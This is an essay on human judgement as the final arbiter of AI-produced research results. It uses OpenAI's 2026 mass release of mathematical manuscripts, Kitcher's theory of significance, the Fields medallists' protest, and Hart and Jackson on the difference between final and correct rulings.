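# Human Judgement as the Final Arbiter of Which AI Results Matter: Oversight Roles and Their Limits

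## What people are asked to judge

Human review is the usual safeguard on artificial intelligence (AI) output. Before a machine-written proof enters a journal or a machine's diagnosis reaches a patient, a person judges its worth. Those who rely on this safeguard assume that the reviewer can tell sound outputs from faulty ones and important outputs from trivial ones, and has time to do so. In the autumn of 2026, a single release of mathematics made that assumption harder to defend.

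### The release of 6 October 2026

On that day OpenAI posted 722 research manuscripts, produced by an unreleased internal model, on GitHub. They addressed 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). (In November, Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* gave the number of results as 377.) OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports, so it chose to publish results for roughly one problem in eleven.

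*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis that appeared four days after the release, reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 235 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. For 42% of the 372, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

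The results were cheap to produce. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, put the average at roughly three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000.

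The best-known result, which did not come from that standard procedure, concerns the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture is about the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It places all the zeros that matter on one line, where a coordinate called the real part equals 1/2. Until October nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width beside that line. A 199-page paper in the release rules them out wherever the real part exceeds 7/8, a theorem known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

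Errors surfaced within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. The Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) lists the changes, which ranged from mended proofs and corrected statements to one outdated citation. Leech and colleagues still counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs on 10 October, and they rightly regard repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. But three out of 722 is a poor estimate of the error rate, because almost nobody could have read more than a few of the papers closely in the first days. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", meaning results without a Lean proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes this warning.

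Mathematicians reacted with awe and alarm, often in the same message. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported that Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The Fields Medal is the most famous prize in mathematics. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short statements over the following days. Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann result as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu opened the list for group theory, his own field, and found nearly all of its major open problems there. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that seemed unrelated to him. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning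 the craft.

Others were angry. Henry Wilton wrote that the release would be "a great way to go about it" if OpenAI wanted to destroy the mathematical community, since open problems give that community long-term goals and a way to measure progress. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, and Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, reshared its statement, 金融界 reports. The statement included the line "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) noted that people widely mocked that line, and that the association speaks for its members, not all mathematicians.

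### Five questions about one output

Some of these people disputed whether the proofs are correct, others whether the theorems are worth having, and others whether a company should publish this way. An AI output raises at least five questions, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the others.

People are asked to judge whether a result is correct, which for a proof means whether every step follows. Even specialists need time to check this. Wilton expected months of work on the papers in his own area. Checking a single paper may also not be enough. The release contains a 62-page proof that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so anyone who accepts it on the strength of its written argument has to accept those as well. The three withdrawals followed the same pattern,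 in which one mistake undermined the results that depended on it.

People are asked to judge whether a result is new. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls the backlash OpenAI faced after some of its researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5, an earlier model, in October 2025. GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in print, to problems that a well-known website still listed as open. The mathematics was fine, but the researchers were wrong about its novelty. Catching that kind of mistake takes knowledge of the literature more than skill at checking proofs.

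People are asked to judge whether a result matters. Wu noticed that some colleagues, on the day of the release, were still insisting that the solved problems in their fields had never been very important. They may have been right, or they may have been consoling themselves, and checking the proofs would not show which. The research group Epoch AI met the same difficulty when it built a collection of open problems to track what AI can do. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that results differ in significance and that the group relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort the problems into tiers. A result's importance can also change quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November, about six weeks after the release, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The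 quasi-Riemann theorem is still true, but it now follows from this stronger result.

People are asked to judge whether anyone should act on a result. In pure mathematics, that mostly means building on it rather than putting it to practical use. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implication of any of the October results. He did not expect engineers to deploy the new method for computing Fourier transforms, a standard operation in signal processing, because its theoretical saving is so slight. He thought it foolish to hold this against the work. He argued that if human mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 cases, they would find uses for some of them.

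OpenAI named no individual authors to answer for the work, and Wilton objected to that. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI tries to correct errors when it learns of them and withdraws a paper that it cannot repair. This deals with the manuscript but leaves open who bears the loss when another researcher has spent half a year building on a faulty one.

### A tumour and a benefit claim

The same questions arise in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026), an article for pathologists, describes SPARK, a system from Cologne. Its language model proposes features of tumour tissue that might be informative and writes code to measure each one. The resulting measurements can be used to predict, among other things, a tumour's microsatellite status, a property of its DNA that helps doctors choose a treatment.

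Suppose SPARK proposes a feature that predicts this status well. Checking whether the prediction is correct requires laboratory tests, preferably on tumours from other hospitals, and checking whether the feature is new requires a search of the pathology literature. The feature might matter a great deal if it explained something about the disease, or very little if a cheap test already gave the same answer. An oncologist deciding whether to choose a drug based on it needs a higher standard than a journal editor does, because a prediction can be accurate enough to publish and still too unreliable to guide treatment. Lotz and Wenzel leave responsibility with people, and they note that EU law already requires a pathologist to validate such outputs before clinical use. They add that only someone who is able to check a result can bear responsibility for it.

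In an invented example from public administration, a town's housing office runs a system that compares benefit claims with tax records. The system flags a household as overpaid and drafts a letter that would stop the payments. The caseworker can check whether the income figure is right and whether the family already reported the change last month, in which case the flag adds nothing new. Then she has to decide whether the discrepancy is large enough to matter, and whether to stop the payments, ask for documents or leave the claim alone. Even if the figure is accurate, sending the letter could be a mistake, for example because the rules allow a delay for families who would otherwise lose their home. If the family does lose its home, people will ask whether the caseworker, the office or the firm that sold the system is to blame.

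### Reviewer, human in the loop, final arbiter

The caseworker is a *reviewer*, which here means anyone whom an institution asks to accept, reject, rank or act on an AI output. Her office also has a *human in the loop*, meaning that an AI output takes effect only after a person has had the chance to approve, change or reject it. The term refers only to this order of events, not to how carefully the person looks. Her office would still have a human in the loop if she cleared two hundred letters in a morning without opening a file.

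If the family appeals, a tribunal may overrule her, so she is probably not the *final arbiter*. The final arbiter is the person or body whose verdict settles a question within an institution, whether or not the verdict is accurate. Once the last appeal has failed, the matter is closed even if the tribunal misread the file.

People often hold one of these roles without the others. Most mathematicians who read the October manuscripts were reviewers but not in the loop, because OpenAI had already published them. Wilton complained that the company also didn't submit the papers to journals, so no editor could accept or reject them.

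### Why polish is no sign of quality

Reviewers have long used good presentation as a shortcut for judging papers. A clear, well-organised paper takes effort, and human authors who do not understand their subject seldom manage to write one. The shortcut works much less well on AI output because of how that output is produced.

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next, adding them piece by piece. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further by rewarding answers that score well. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It splits a task into parts, searches the web or writes and runs a script, reads the result back in as text, and repeats until it reaches a final answer. Some of these steps include real tests. SPARK, for example, tried out each piece of code on ten small image samples,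 and if the code failed, a second agent could revise it up to three times. Such a test shows that the code runs, but not that it measures anything worth measuring. The model produces the write-up by the same word-by-word process, and after training on many scientific papers it can imitate their style whether or not the argument is sound.

First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, consisted of ten research-level problems set by specialists. The Sociable reported that publicly available models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, returned confident proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's own attempts at the problems, concedes that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review". The October model is far stronger than the ones in that trial, so the proportion of bad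 proofs has surely fallen. But the manuscripts with the wrong sign also went out as finished papers. The October write-ups were unevenly polished. Wilton's first impression was that they "vary wildly in quality", and an awkwardly written one may well contain a correct proof.

References and explanations are weak guides too. According to research that Lotz and Wenzel summarise, models that can search the web now seldom invent sources, but in roughly a quarter to a half of their citations, the source is real and on topic but does not support the specific claim. A reader who checks only that the source exists will miss this. Asking the model how it reached a result is of limited help, because its explanation does not reliably match the process that produced the answer. The full record of an agent's steps is usually too long for anyone to read. For the October release, OpenAI published summaries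 of the model's reasoning for ten results.

The remaining option is to read the work itself, which takes a person about as long as before. A result that took three hours of computing may take a specialist weeks to check. Lotz and Wenzel see the same imbalance in journals, conferences and funding agencies, where submissions written with AI arrive faster than referees can assess them, and they conclude that checking has become the bottleneck. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results. These may help with the most celebrated theorems, but they are unlikely to cover each of the 722 papers, let alone each letter from the housing office.

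People therefore have the final say on a growing amount of work that they have little time to read and often lack some of the background to follow. How well they judge it may differ across the five questions, since someone who is very good at finding the gap in a proof may not be especially good at telling whether the theorem was worth proving.

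## Significance, and how it differs from correctness, novelty and difficulty

Whether Xiaolei Wu's colleagues were right to call the solved problems unimportant depends on what importance is, and people who argue about it seldom define it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave an answer in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), a book on what science should aim at. His answer suits machine-written results rather well, because it starts from the observation that there is no limit to the number of true statements.

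### Endless truths, and the few that people want

In *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, Brown (2010) uses his own office to illustrate that a truth need not be significant. There are infinitely many truths about what the room contains and how that changes over time, and nobody wants them. A science that aimed only at truth could devote all its resources to collecting them. Kitcher therefore took the aim to be *significant* truth, and he compared science to map-making. A subway map distorts distances and omits hills, so it works for a passenger but not for a hiker, and an electoral map leaves out roads. Kitcher thought it absurd to hope for an ideal atlas that would serve every purpose. He held that whether a truth matters depends on what it is for, just as the quality of a map does.

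Kitcher looked for an objective standard of significance. He considered whether a truth matters because it states a law of nature, identifies a basic cause, or helps to unify the sciences. For each, he asked why that would be valuable, and he found no answer that left out human interests. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, considers the suggestion that a truth matters when it leads to further truths. But a truth that helps someone catalogue trivia leads to a great many, so the further truths would have to be significant themselves, and their significance would still need explaining. Inquiries also can't be ranked by the number of truths they yield, since most could yield infinitely many. A Carnegie Council review of Kitcher's book quotes his conclusion that scientists take up issues "significant for people at a particular stage in the evolution of human culture".

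A result is significant, for some group of people at some time, to the degree that it helps with questions they have practical or intellectual reason to ask. A claim that a result is important is therefore incomplete until it specifies the people and the question. This definition makes significance relative to people's interests, but it doesn't make truth relative, and Kitcher never suggested that truth was. Whether a particular bacterium causes syphilis, for example, does not depend on anyone's interests.

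### How a question inherits significance

Most research questions would not occur to anyone outside the field. Kitcher argued that they inherit their significance, and he drew this inheritance as a *significance graph*, in which arrows link questions, claims, techniques and equipment. An arrow from one question to another means that the second matters because of the first.

Magnus gives an example from medicine, set before anyone had found the bacterium that causes syphilis. The top question is how to maintain human health. Below it are the questions of what causes syphilis and how doctors can treat it. Both give significance to a fourth question, how cases of syphilis vary with climate and season. Researchers studied this because the pattern might hold a clue to the cause or to a treatment. Once they had found the bacterium, they no longer needed the clue, and the climate question lost its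 significance, although the data were as accurate as before. The quasi-Riemann theorem lost part of its value in the same way in November, when the proof of the full hypothesis made it unnecessary as a stepping stone, though its method may still interest people.

The questions at the top of a graph don't get their significance from other questions. Some are there because people want something practical, such as health. Kitcher attributes others to "natural curiosity". He says people want to know what dinosaurs were like or what is out there in the night sky, and think something is wrong with a person who can't see the point of asking. Brown considers this a weak basis for the significance of science. He applies Kitcher's own test and asks what would be so valuable about knowing the answers to these "natural" questions. Kitcher has little to offer in reply except that we regard some people's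 curiosity as healthy and think others dull or obsessed with trifles. Brown doubts that people agree about this as widely as Kitcher needs them to. He prefers the philosopher John Dewey's idea that inquiry begins when a concrete situation becomes a problem for someone, and that a question is significant when the problem behind it is genuine.

The objection is especially strong for pure mathematics, where a theorem often traces back only to the curiosity of a few hundred specialists. But Dewey's problems are also problems for somebody. Replacing curiosity with problems gives the top of the graph a firmer basis, but significance still depends on people just as much.

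Magnus points out that a graph also can't show how much a question matters, only that it does, and can't combine the interests of people who start from different questions. To address this, Kitcher imagined an ideal deliberation. Citizens learn about one another's preferences and vote on a list of concerns. Experts then tell them which projects would serve those concerns, and how uncertain that advice is. The citizens weigh costs, benefits and ethical objections, vote on an agenda, and decide after the research how to apply the findings. Kitcher meant this as a standard and didn't expect anyone to hold the meetings. Science meets the standard, and is well ordered, if it spends its effort as the deliberators would have chosen.

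Nobody can consult the imaginary voters, so the standard is of little use for ranking 722 manuscripts, but its division of labour is more useful. As Magnus reads Kitcher, citizens choose the questions at the top and experts draw the arrows. A number theorist can tell better than anyone which other questions a new theorem would help with, but her training gives her much less of an advantage in judging whether those questions deserve public money.

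### Understanding, further research and action

A result can help with a question in three ways. It is significant for *understanding* if it lets people see why something is so or how it works. It is significant for *further research* if other researchers can use it, whether as a method, a data set or a reason to drop a line of work. And it is significant for *action* if someone ought to act differently because of it. The climate figures for syphilis mattered for further research and little else, while the discovery of the bacterium mattered in all three ways. SPARK, the pathology system from Cologne, might find a tissue feature that predicts a tumour's DNA status well enough to guide treatment, even though nobody can explain why. That feature would matter a lot to an oncologist but, at first, hardly at all to a biologist trying to understand the disease.

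Significance is different from correctness, novelty and difficulty. A proof's correctness depends on the proof itself, its novelty on what other people have already found, and its difficulty on who was trying to prove it. A problem can also become much easier while its answer remains just as important. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of navigation in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem, with large rewards for progress. Satellites now give anyone their position without any expertise, but a captain has as much reason as ever to want to know where the ship is.

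Difficulty used to be a fair clue to significance. Able people do not usually work for years on a hard problem unless they see some point in it, so a long and difficult paper was evidence that someone had thought the question worth the effort. A result that an AI produces in three hours of computing provides no such evidence. The only remaining evidence is that a person once posed the problem, which takes far less effort than working on it for years.

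### Four hard cases

A computer could work out 2 to the power of 1,000,003, and the proof checker Lean could certify the sum of its digits. The resulting theorem would be correct and almost certainly new, and a larger exponent would make it as laborious as anyone likes. But no question that people ask leads to it, so on Kitcher's account it has no significance, which seems right. The possibility that somebody might find a use for it in thirty years isn't a reason to read it unless there is a particular reason to expect one. Other neglected work has turned out to be useful, but the same possibility exists for every useless theorem.

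Few people would request theorems like that, so they rarely take up a reviewer's time. Questions that have outlived their purpose are more troublesome. In *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026), a post about the history of computer science, Ben Recht describes a pattern he sees across applied mathematics. Researchers build an elaborate mathematical model to solve a practical problem. The model raises its own puzzles, which attract problem-solvers, and dozens of papers on them follow after everyone has forgotten the original problem. In Kitcher's terms, the arrow from the practical question has disappeared, as it did for syphilis and climate, but nobody noticed because no single discovery marked the change. Such a question can stay on lists of open problems for decades.

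The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Since 1965, computers have calculated it with the fast Fourier transform, which takes on the order of n log n steps for n samples. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, notes that this method runs in every MRI scanner and mobile phone, and that researchers had long wondered whether the logarithm was necessary. One of OpenAI's October papers showed that it is unnecessary by giving an algorithm that needs very slightly fewer steps. The new algorithm has no practical use. The applied mathematician Cook (2026) writes in *Faster Fourier Transform* that the old method is no longer the fastest "in some VERY theoretical sense".

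On 24 November OpenAI settled how much anyone could gain in linear circuits, a standard theoretical model in which each step forms a weighted sum of two values already computed. The minimum number of steps is n times the square root of log n, apart from factors that grow even more slowly. For a million samples, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the two formulas differ by a factor of roughly four and a half. A program would not necessarily run four and a half times as fast, because such formulas leave out constant multipliers, which can easily cancel the gain, and the model ignores practical matters such as moving data in and out of memory.

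The result therefore has almost no significance for action at present, but it has a lot for understanding, because it answers a question about one of the most widely used algorithms in existence, and the answer surprised people. A companion result on multiplying whole numbers was even more surprising. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026), David Harvey of UNSW Sydney remarks that most of the results in the October release were at least believed to be true, whereas this one was not. Experts had generally expected n log n to be the best possible bound for multiplication too. A theorem that overturns a common expectation also matters for further research, because people who believed a better method was impossible had no reason to look for one.

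Recht would probably be less impressed. He thinks there is no better example of forgetting the original problem than complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps a computation needs. He traces its vocabulary to a 1965 paper by Jack Edmonds, who wanted to call his method for pairing off the points of a network efficient. Trying every possible pairing would also solve the problem, but the number of pairings is exponentially large. Edmonds used "efficient" in its dictionary sense, roughly "adequate in operation", which is far from a concern with the square root of a logarithm. If Recht is right, the Fourier question no longer gets much of its importance from the wish for faster computers, and curiosity has to justify it. Many mathematicians would say that curiosity is enough. An engineer who calls the theorem unimportant and a theorist who calls it a landmark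 can both be correct, provided each says what purpose they have in mind.

Suppose a machine proves a celebrated conjecture with three hundred pages of routine case-checking, using only methods that specialists already knew. Other mathematicians may have proved theorems that assume the conjecture, and those results now hold unconditionally. This makes the proof significant for further research, regardless of how it was found. It has little significance for understanding, because a reader who finished it would know that the conjecture is true but have little more idea why. It does show, however, that the problem could be solved without the new idea people had thought it needed.

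It is hard to say how often this happens. OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August 2026, and Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, discussed them a few days later in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). One solution constructed the first "non-sofic" group, which many people regarded as among the most wanted objects in group theory. Another settled how fast certain numbers grow in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure, a result Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see in his lifetime. He rejected the idea that language models are good only at finding counterexamples, since they can also prove difficult statements, but he had no crisp account of which problems suit them. It is also not always clear what counts as a new idea. Roman Sauer recognised an old technique in two of the October solutions, but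 it was not previously known to work there.

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a set of enzymes associated with an array of repeated DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system on which gene editing is based. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). The enzymes' function was unknown, as *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reported, and was still unknown in early October.

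Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) argues by analogy that the enzyme system is important. CRISPR was first noticed as an odd repeat in the DNA of some bacteria. Enzymes from bacterial immune systems became the tools that launched the biotechnology industry, and an enzyme from a microbe in a Yellowstone hot spring became the basis of the DNA-copying method used in much of modern diagnostics. All three examples are successes, however, and judging the odds for a new oddity also requires knowing how many unusual repeats and enzymes biologists have catalogued that led nowhere. When the system was announced, it had some significance for further research, because a biologist who saw it would have good reason to ask what it does, but its significance for medicine was a forecast.

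Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then disputed the discovery's novelty. He told reporters that Anthropic had "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team, which the team had shared with Claude. Hunt reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right, the enzymes are just as important, because what they do in a cell doesn't depend on who found them first. But Anthropic had also presented the discovery as evidence that Claude could make such a finding with only high-level direction from scientists. Mestre's objection bears directly on that claim, which matters to anyone deciding how much research to hand over to machines.

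### The medallists' argument

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. It is the best-known recent statement of the view that a solved problem and a significant result are different things, and its argument goes roughly like this:

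1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding and insight.
2. Solving problems is a tool for reaching that goal and a proxy for it. The proxy used to be a good one, because the solution of a famous problem was "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". Mathematicians then worked those over in talks and simplified them, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook.
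3. AI companies pursue solutions as a benchmark for their models.
4. Anyone who pursues a proxy for its own sake can lose the goal. Solutions announced in a rush leave no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or credit earlier work, and a flood of true-or-false verdicts could destroy the ground in which ideas grow.

The medallists conclude that the companies' push is harmful to mathematics.

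The opening premise has a well-known ancestor. William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians have no quota of theorems to fill. "What we are producing is human understanding", he wrote, and he judged the work by whether it helps people to think more clearly about mathematics. By that standard a proof nobody has absorbed is unfinished business, however sound it may be. (Whether people must be able to follow a proof before they may rely on it is a separate matter.)

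Gowers rejects this premise as the medallists state it. He agreed with much of their declaration, but writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that perhaps his main reason for not signing was that mathematicians have different motivations. Some solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along this range, and he counts himself among those whose temperament the medallists seem to consider wrong. He also discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him.

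This is a good objection to a single official goal for mathematics, and it fits Kitcher, who would expect different people to rank different questions highest. It is a weaker reason to welcome the large number of machine solutions. Someone who mainly wants to solve problems doesn't get to when a machine solves them first, and may well lose more than a colleague who mainly wanted to understand and can at least read the proof.

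M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, accepts that mathematics is about understanding. His reply, which Proofs and Prompts published with Nguyen's, disputes the part of the argument that blames the companies. He writes that they have commercial objectives, so nobody had reason to expect their aims to match those of mathematicians. He finds the complaint even stranger because Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had spent years encouraging colleagues to work with AI. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier and had since written that the situation had markedly deteriorated. Doğan adds that mathematicians were pursuing the proxy themselves long before this. Departments count papers and citations, and hiring committees judge young researchers by their publication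 lists. He says it would be odd to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being very good at producing it.

The medallists could accept all of this and keep their conclusion, because a bad incentive does more damage when output becomes easy to produce. But Doğan's point changes what one would do about the incentive, since universities can decide what to count when they hire but can't set OpenAI's goals.

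Nguyen disputes the claim that machine-made solutions will lose touch with understanding. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he thinks that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians once relied on geometric constructions, and later on symbols, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, a kind of periodic table of symmetries, takes up thousands of pages written over decades, more than any individual can fully absorb. Researchers routinely use theorems they have never fully understood. It may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and Nguyen suspects that this could be healthy, since it would force them to decide what is worth understanding.

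Nguyen's history is sound, but mathematicians who cite a theorem they haven't digested generally rely on someone else having digested it, and for most of the October papers there may be no such person yet. Nguyen also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and says that people should welcome machine-generated truths "that we find useful". That condition still depends on significance, because someone has to find the truths useful, and to do that they must know at least what the theorem states and what it could help with.

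Gowers's childhood illustrates two sides of the medallists' fear about fertile ground. At about eleven he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third cube, and likewise for every higher power. He tried to prove it by listing the differences between successive cubes, then the differences of those differences. He didn't prove the theorem, but he found that if you start with the nth powers and keep taking differences, you always end up with the same number repeated, 1 × 2 × … × n. When a teacher later covered the subject, he understood it far better for having found it himself. Gowers tells the story in support of the declaration, to show that people learn from problems they fail to solve. But Euler had dealt with the case of cubes more than two hundred years earlier, and the boy learned just as much because he didn't know that. Solved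 problems can teach beginners well. Professional researchers are worse off because they need problems nobody has solved, and Henry Wilton's complaint in October was about these researchers.

In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, argues that the purpose of research is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He admits that he too fears for his job, but he thinks many recent statements and opinion pieces confuse such fears with that purpose. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but opposes leaving problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working.

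Whether machine solutions enlarge understanding is partly a factual matter, and Harvey's note on integer multiplication, written two weeks after the October release, is some early evidence. He credits the model with "brilliant ideas", which is evidence against the worry that its solutions lack insight. He also says that long discussions with an AI system, Claude Fable 5.1, helped him to understand the new algorithms, so AI can help to clear the backlog it creates. The medallists themselves accept that AI could speed up genuine understanding. Yet Harvey, an expert on exactly this problem, had not checked most of the details and called the result only plausible. He believes that OpenAI's own staff mostly do not understand the papers they released. Mathematicians can extract the ideas, but the work is slow even with AI's help. If Doğan is right about what universities reward, a young researcher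 who spends a year explaining a machine's theorem will have less to put on a publication list than one who proves a minor theorem of her own.

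## What makes a judge final: authority, accuracy and responsibility

If a result matters only in relation to what people want to know or do, it seems natural that people should have the final say on which results matter. The International Mathematical Union, a worldwide federation of mathematical societies, took this position in June 2026 when it endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). Its vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that human judgement must guide the future of mathematical research, which could mean any of three things.

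She could have meant that people's verdicts make a result significant, much as a vote makes somebody mayor. On this constitutive claim, a theorem is important because the profession treats it as important, so the profession as a whole can't be wrong about its importance. She could also have meant that people detect significance better than machines do. This detection claim may be true in some fields and false in others, and it may stop being true. Or she could have meant that people have the right or duty to decide, whether or not they decide well. A family that could lose its housing benefit might accept this authority claim and insist on a decision from an official who has to answer for it, even if the family knew that the software makes fewer mistakes.

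A test with known right answers could refute the detection claim, but it would have no bearing on the authority claim or on the constitutive claim, which implies that there is no right answer apart from the verdict. People who defend their authority by pointing to their expertise therefore take an unnecessary risk, since each better model weakens their case. Even if a machine predicts importance better than experts do, it doesn't follow that the machine should decide.

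### Rulings that are final and wrong

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated finality from correctness in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a scorer. Players without an official apply the scoring rule themselves and argue when they disagree about whether a ball was in. To end the arguments, they appoint a scorer and agree to treat her rulings as final. Hart argues that the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer's job is to apply it. If she calls a good ball out, she has made a mistake, and the player can correctly say so, but he still loses the point.

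Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer decides, so the scorer can't make a mistake. He was arguing against the view that the law is whatever the courts say it is. Its supporters reasoned that because nobody can overrule the highest court, it can't misapply the law, which is like concluding that a scorer in an ordinary game can't get the score wrong.

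In baseball, the official scorer decides matters such as whether a batter reached base on a hit or a fielder's error. According to the rule reproduced in Baseball Rules Academy's *9.01 Official Scorer (General Rules)*, the scorer's report prevails over a league statistician's records if the two differ, but the scorer may not make a decision that conflicts with the rules of the game.

Hart accepted that a game can survive some bad rulings, but if the scorer ignores the rule often enough, the players are really playing a game of scorer's discretion. Institutions that give a person the last word on AI output run a similar risk. If a caseworker clears letters without reading them, the benefit rules still exist, but they no longer protect anyone when the software gets them wrong.

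According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart accepted that courts make new rules at the margin of existing ones, and denied only that this turns judging into scorer's discretion. Judgements of significance probably have a similar margin. A judge can be wrong about whether a new theorem shortens a known proof, but there may be no right answer to whether small advances on ten problems outweigh a large advance on one until some editor gives an answer and others follow it. In such cases the verdict helps to create the standard, so the constitutive claim has some truth in it, but it isn't true in general. A biologist who saw the first known CRISPR repeats and declared that they would never be useful would have been wrong, even if all her colleagues had agreed.

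The best-known remark on finality is Justice Robert Jackson's description of his own court, the United States Supreme Court, in *Brown v. Allen*. The case concerned how federal courts should evaluate the fairness of state trials, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen (1953)*. Prisoners convicted in state courts were asking federal judges to release them through habeas corpus, a writ that allows a prisoner to challenge the grounds for detention. Jackson agreed with the outcome but thought that federal judges were setting aside state convictions far too freely. He wrote that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses a percentage of the decisions because the judges differ in outlook, and that a reversal doesn't prove the higher court has done better justice. A "super-Supreme Court", he argued, would overturn a substantial proportion of the Supreme Court's own reversals.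 He concluded that the justices were "infallible only because we are final", and not final because they were infallible.

Taken literally, that last phrase is false because, as Jackson had just explained, a higher court would often reverse the Court's decisions. He presumably meant that nobody has the authority to officially record its mistakes. This should worry anyone who relies on a final reviewer, because an institution that counts errors by counting successful appeals will find none at the top of its hierarchy, however bad the decisions there are.

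Jackson also gave reasons for letting some decisions stand even though they may be wrong. He thought courts should not have to keep rehearing a prisoner's case on the same question and evidence, though he allowed for new petitions on new evidence. He wanted appeal courts to defer on questions of fact to the trial court, which sees the witnesses and can give each case far more time.

One objection to Jackson's position was that the justices turned down petitions too casually for their refusals to count as final. He took it seriously and blamed the number of petitions, most of which he considered worthless. Someone who must search a haystack, he wrote, is likely to conclude that "the needle is not worth the search". He thought the objection would largely disappear if the justices had few enough petitions to examine each with some care. By this reasoning, a final verdict deserves respect partly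 because the judge gave the case attention. A reviewer who faces several hundred machine-written manuscripts is in much the same position as Jackson's overloaded court.

### The argument from human aims

Nothing in Hart or Jackson requires the final judge to be human. Many tennis tournaments already let cameras and software make the line calls. An argument that people should have the last word on which results matter needs a reason that applies to people and not to machines. The usual reason is that whether a result matters depends on one's aims, that the aims are human, and that those who hold an aim are the proper judges of what serves it.

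Kitcher made a fairly strong case that significance is relative to aims. This gives limited support to the argument for treating human judgement as final, because once someone has fixed an aim, whether a result serves it is a question of fact. For example, a subway passenger chooses his destination but has no special authority on which line will take him there.

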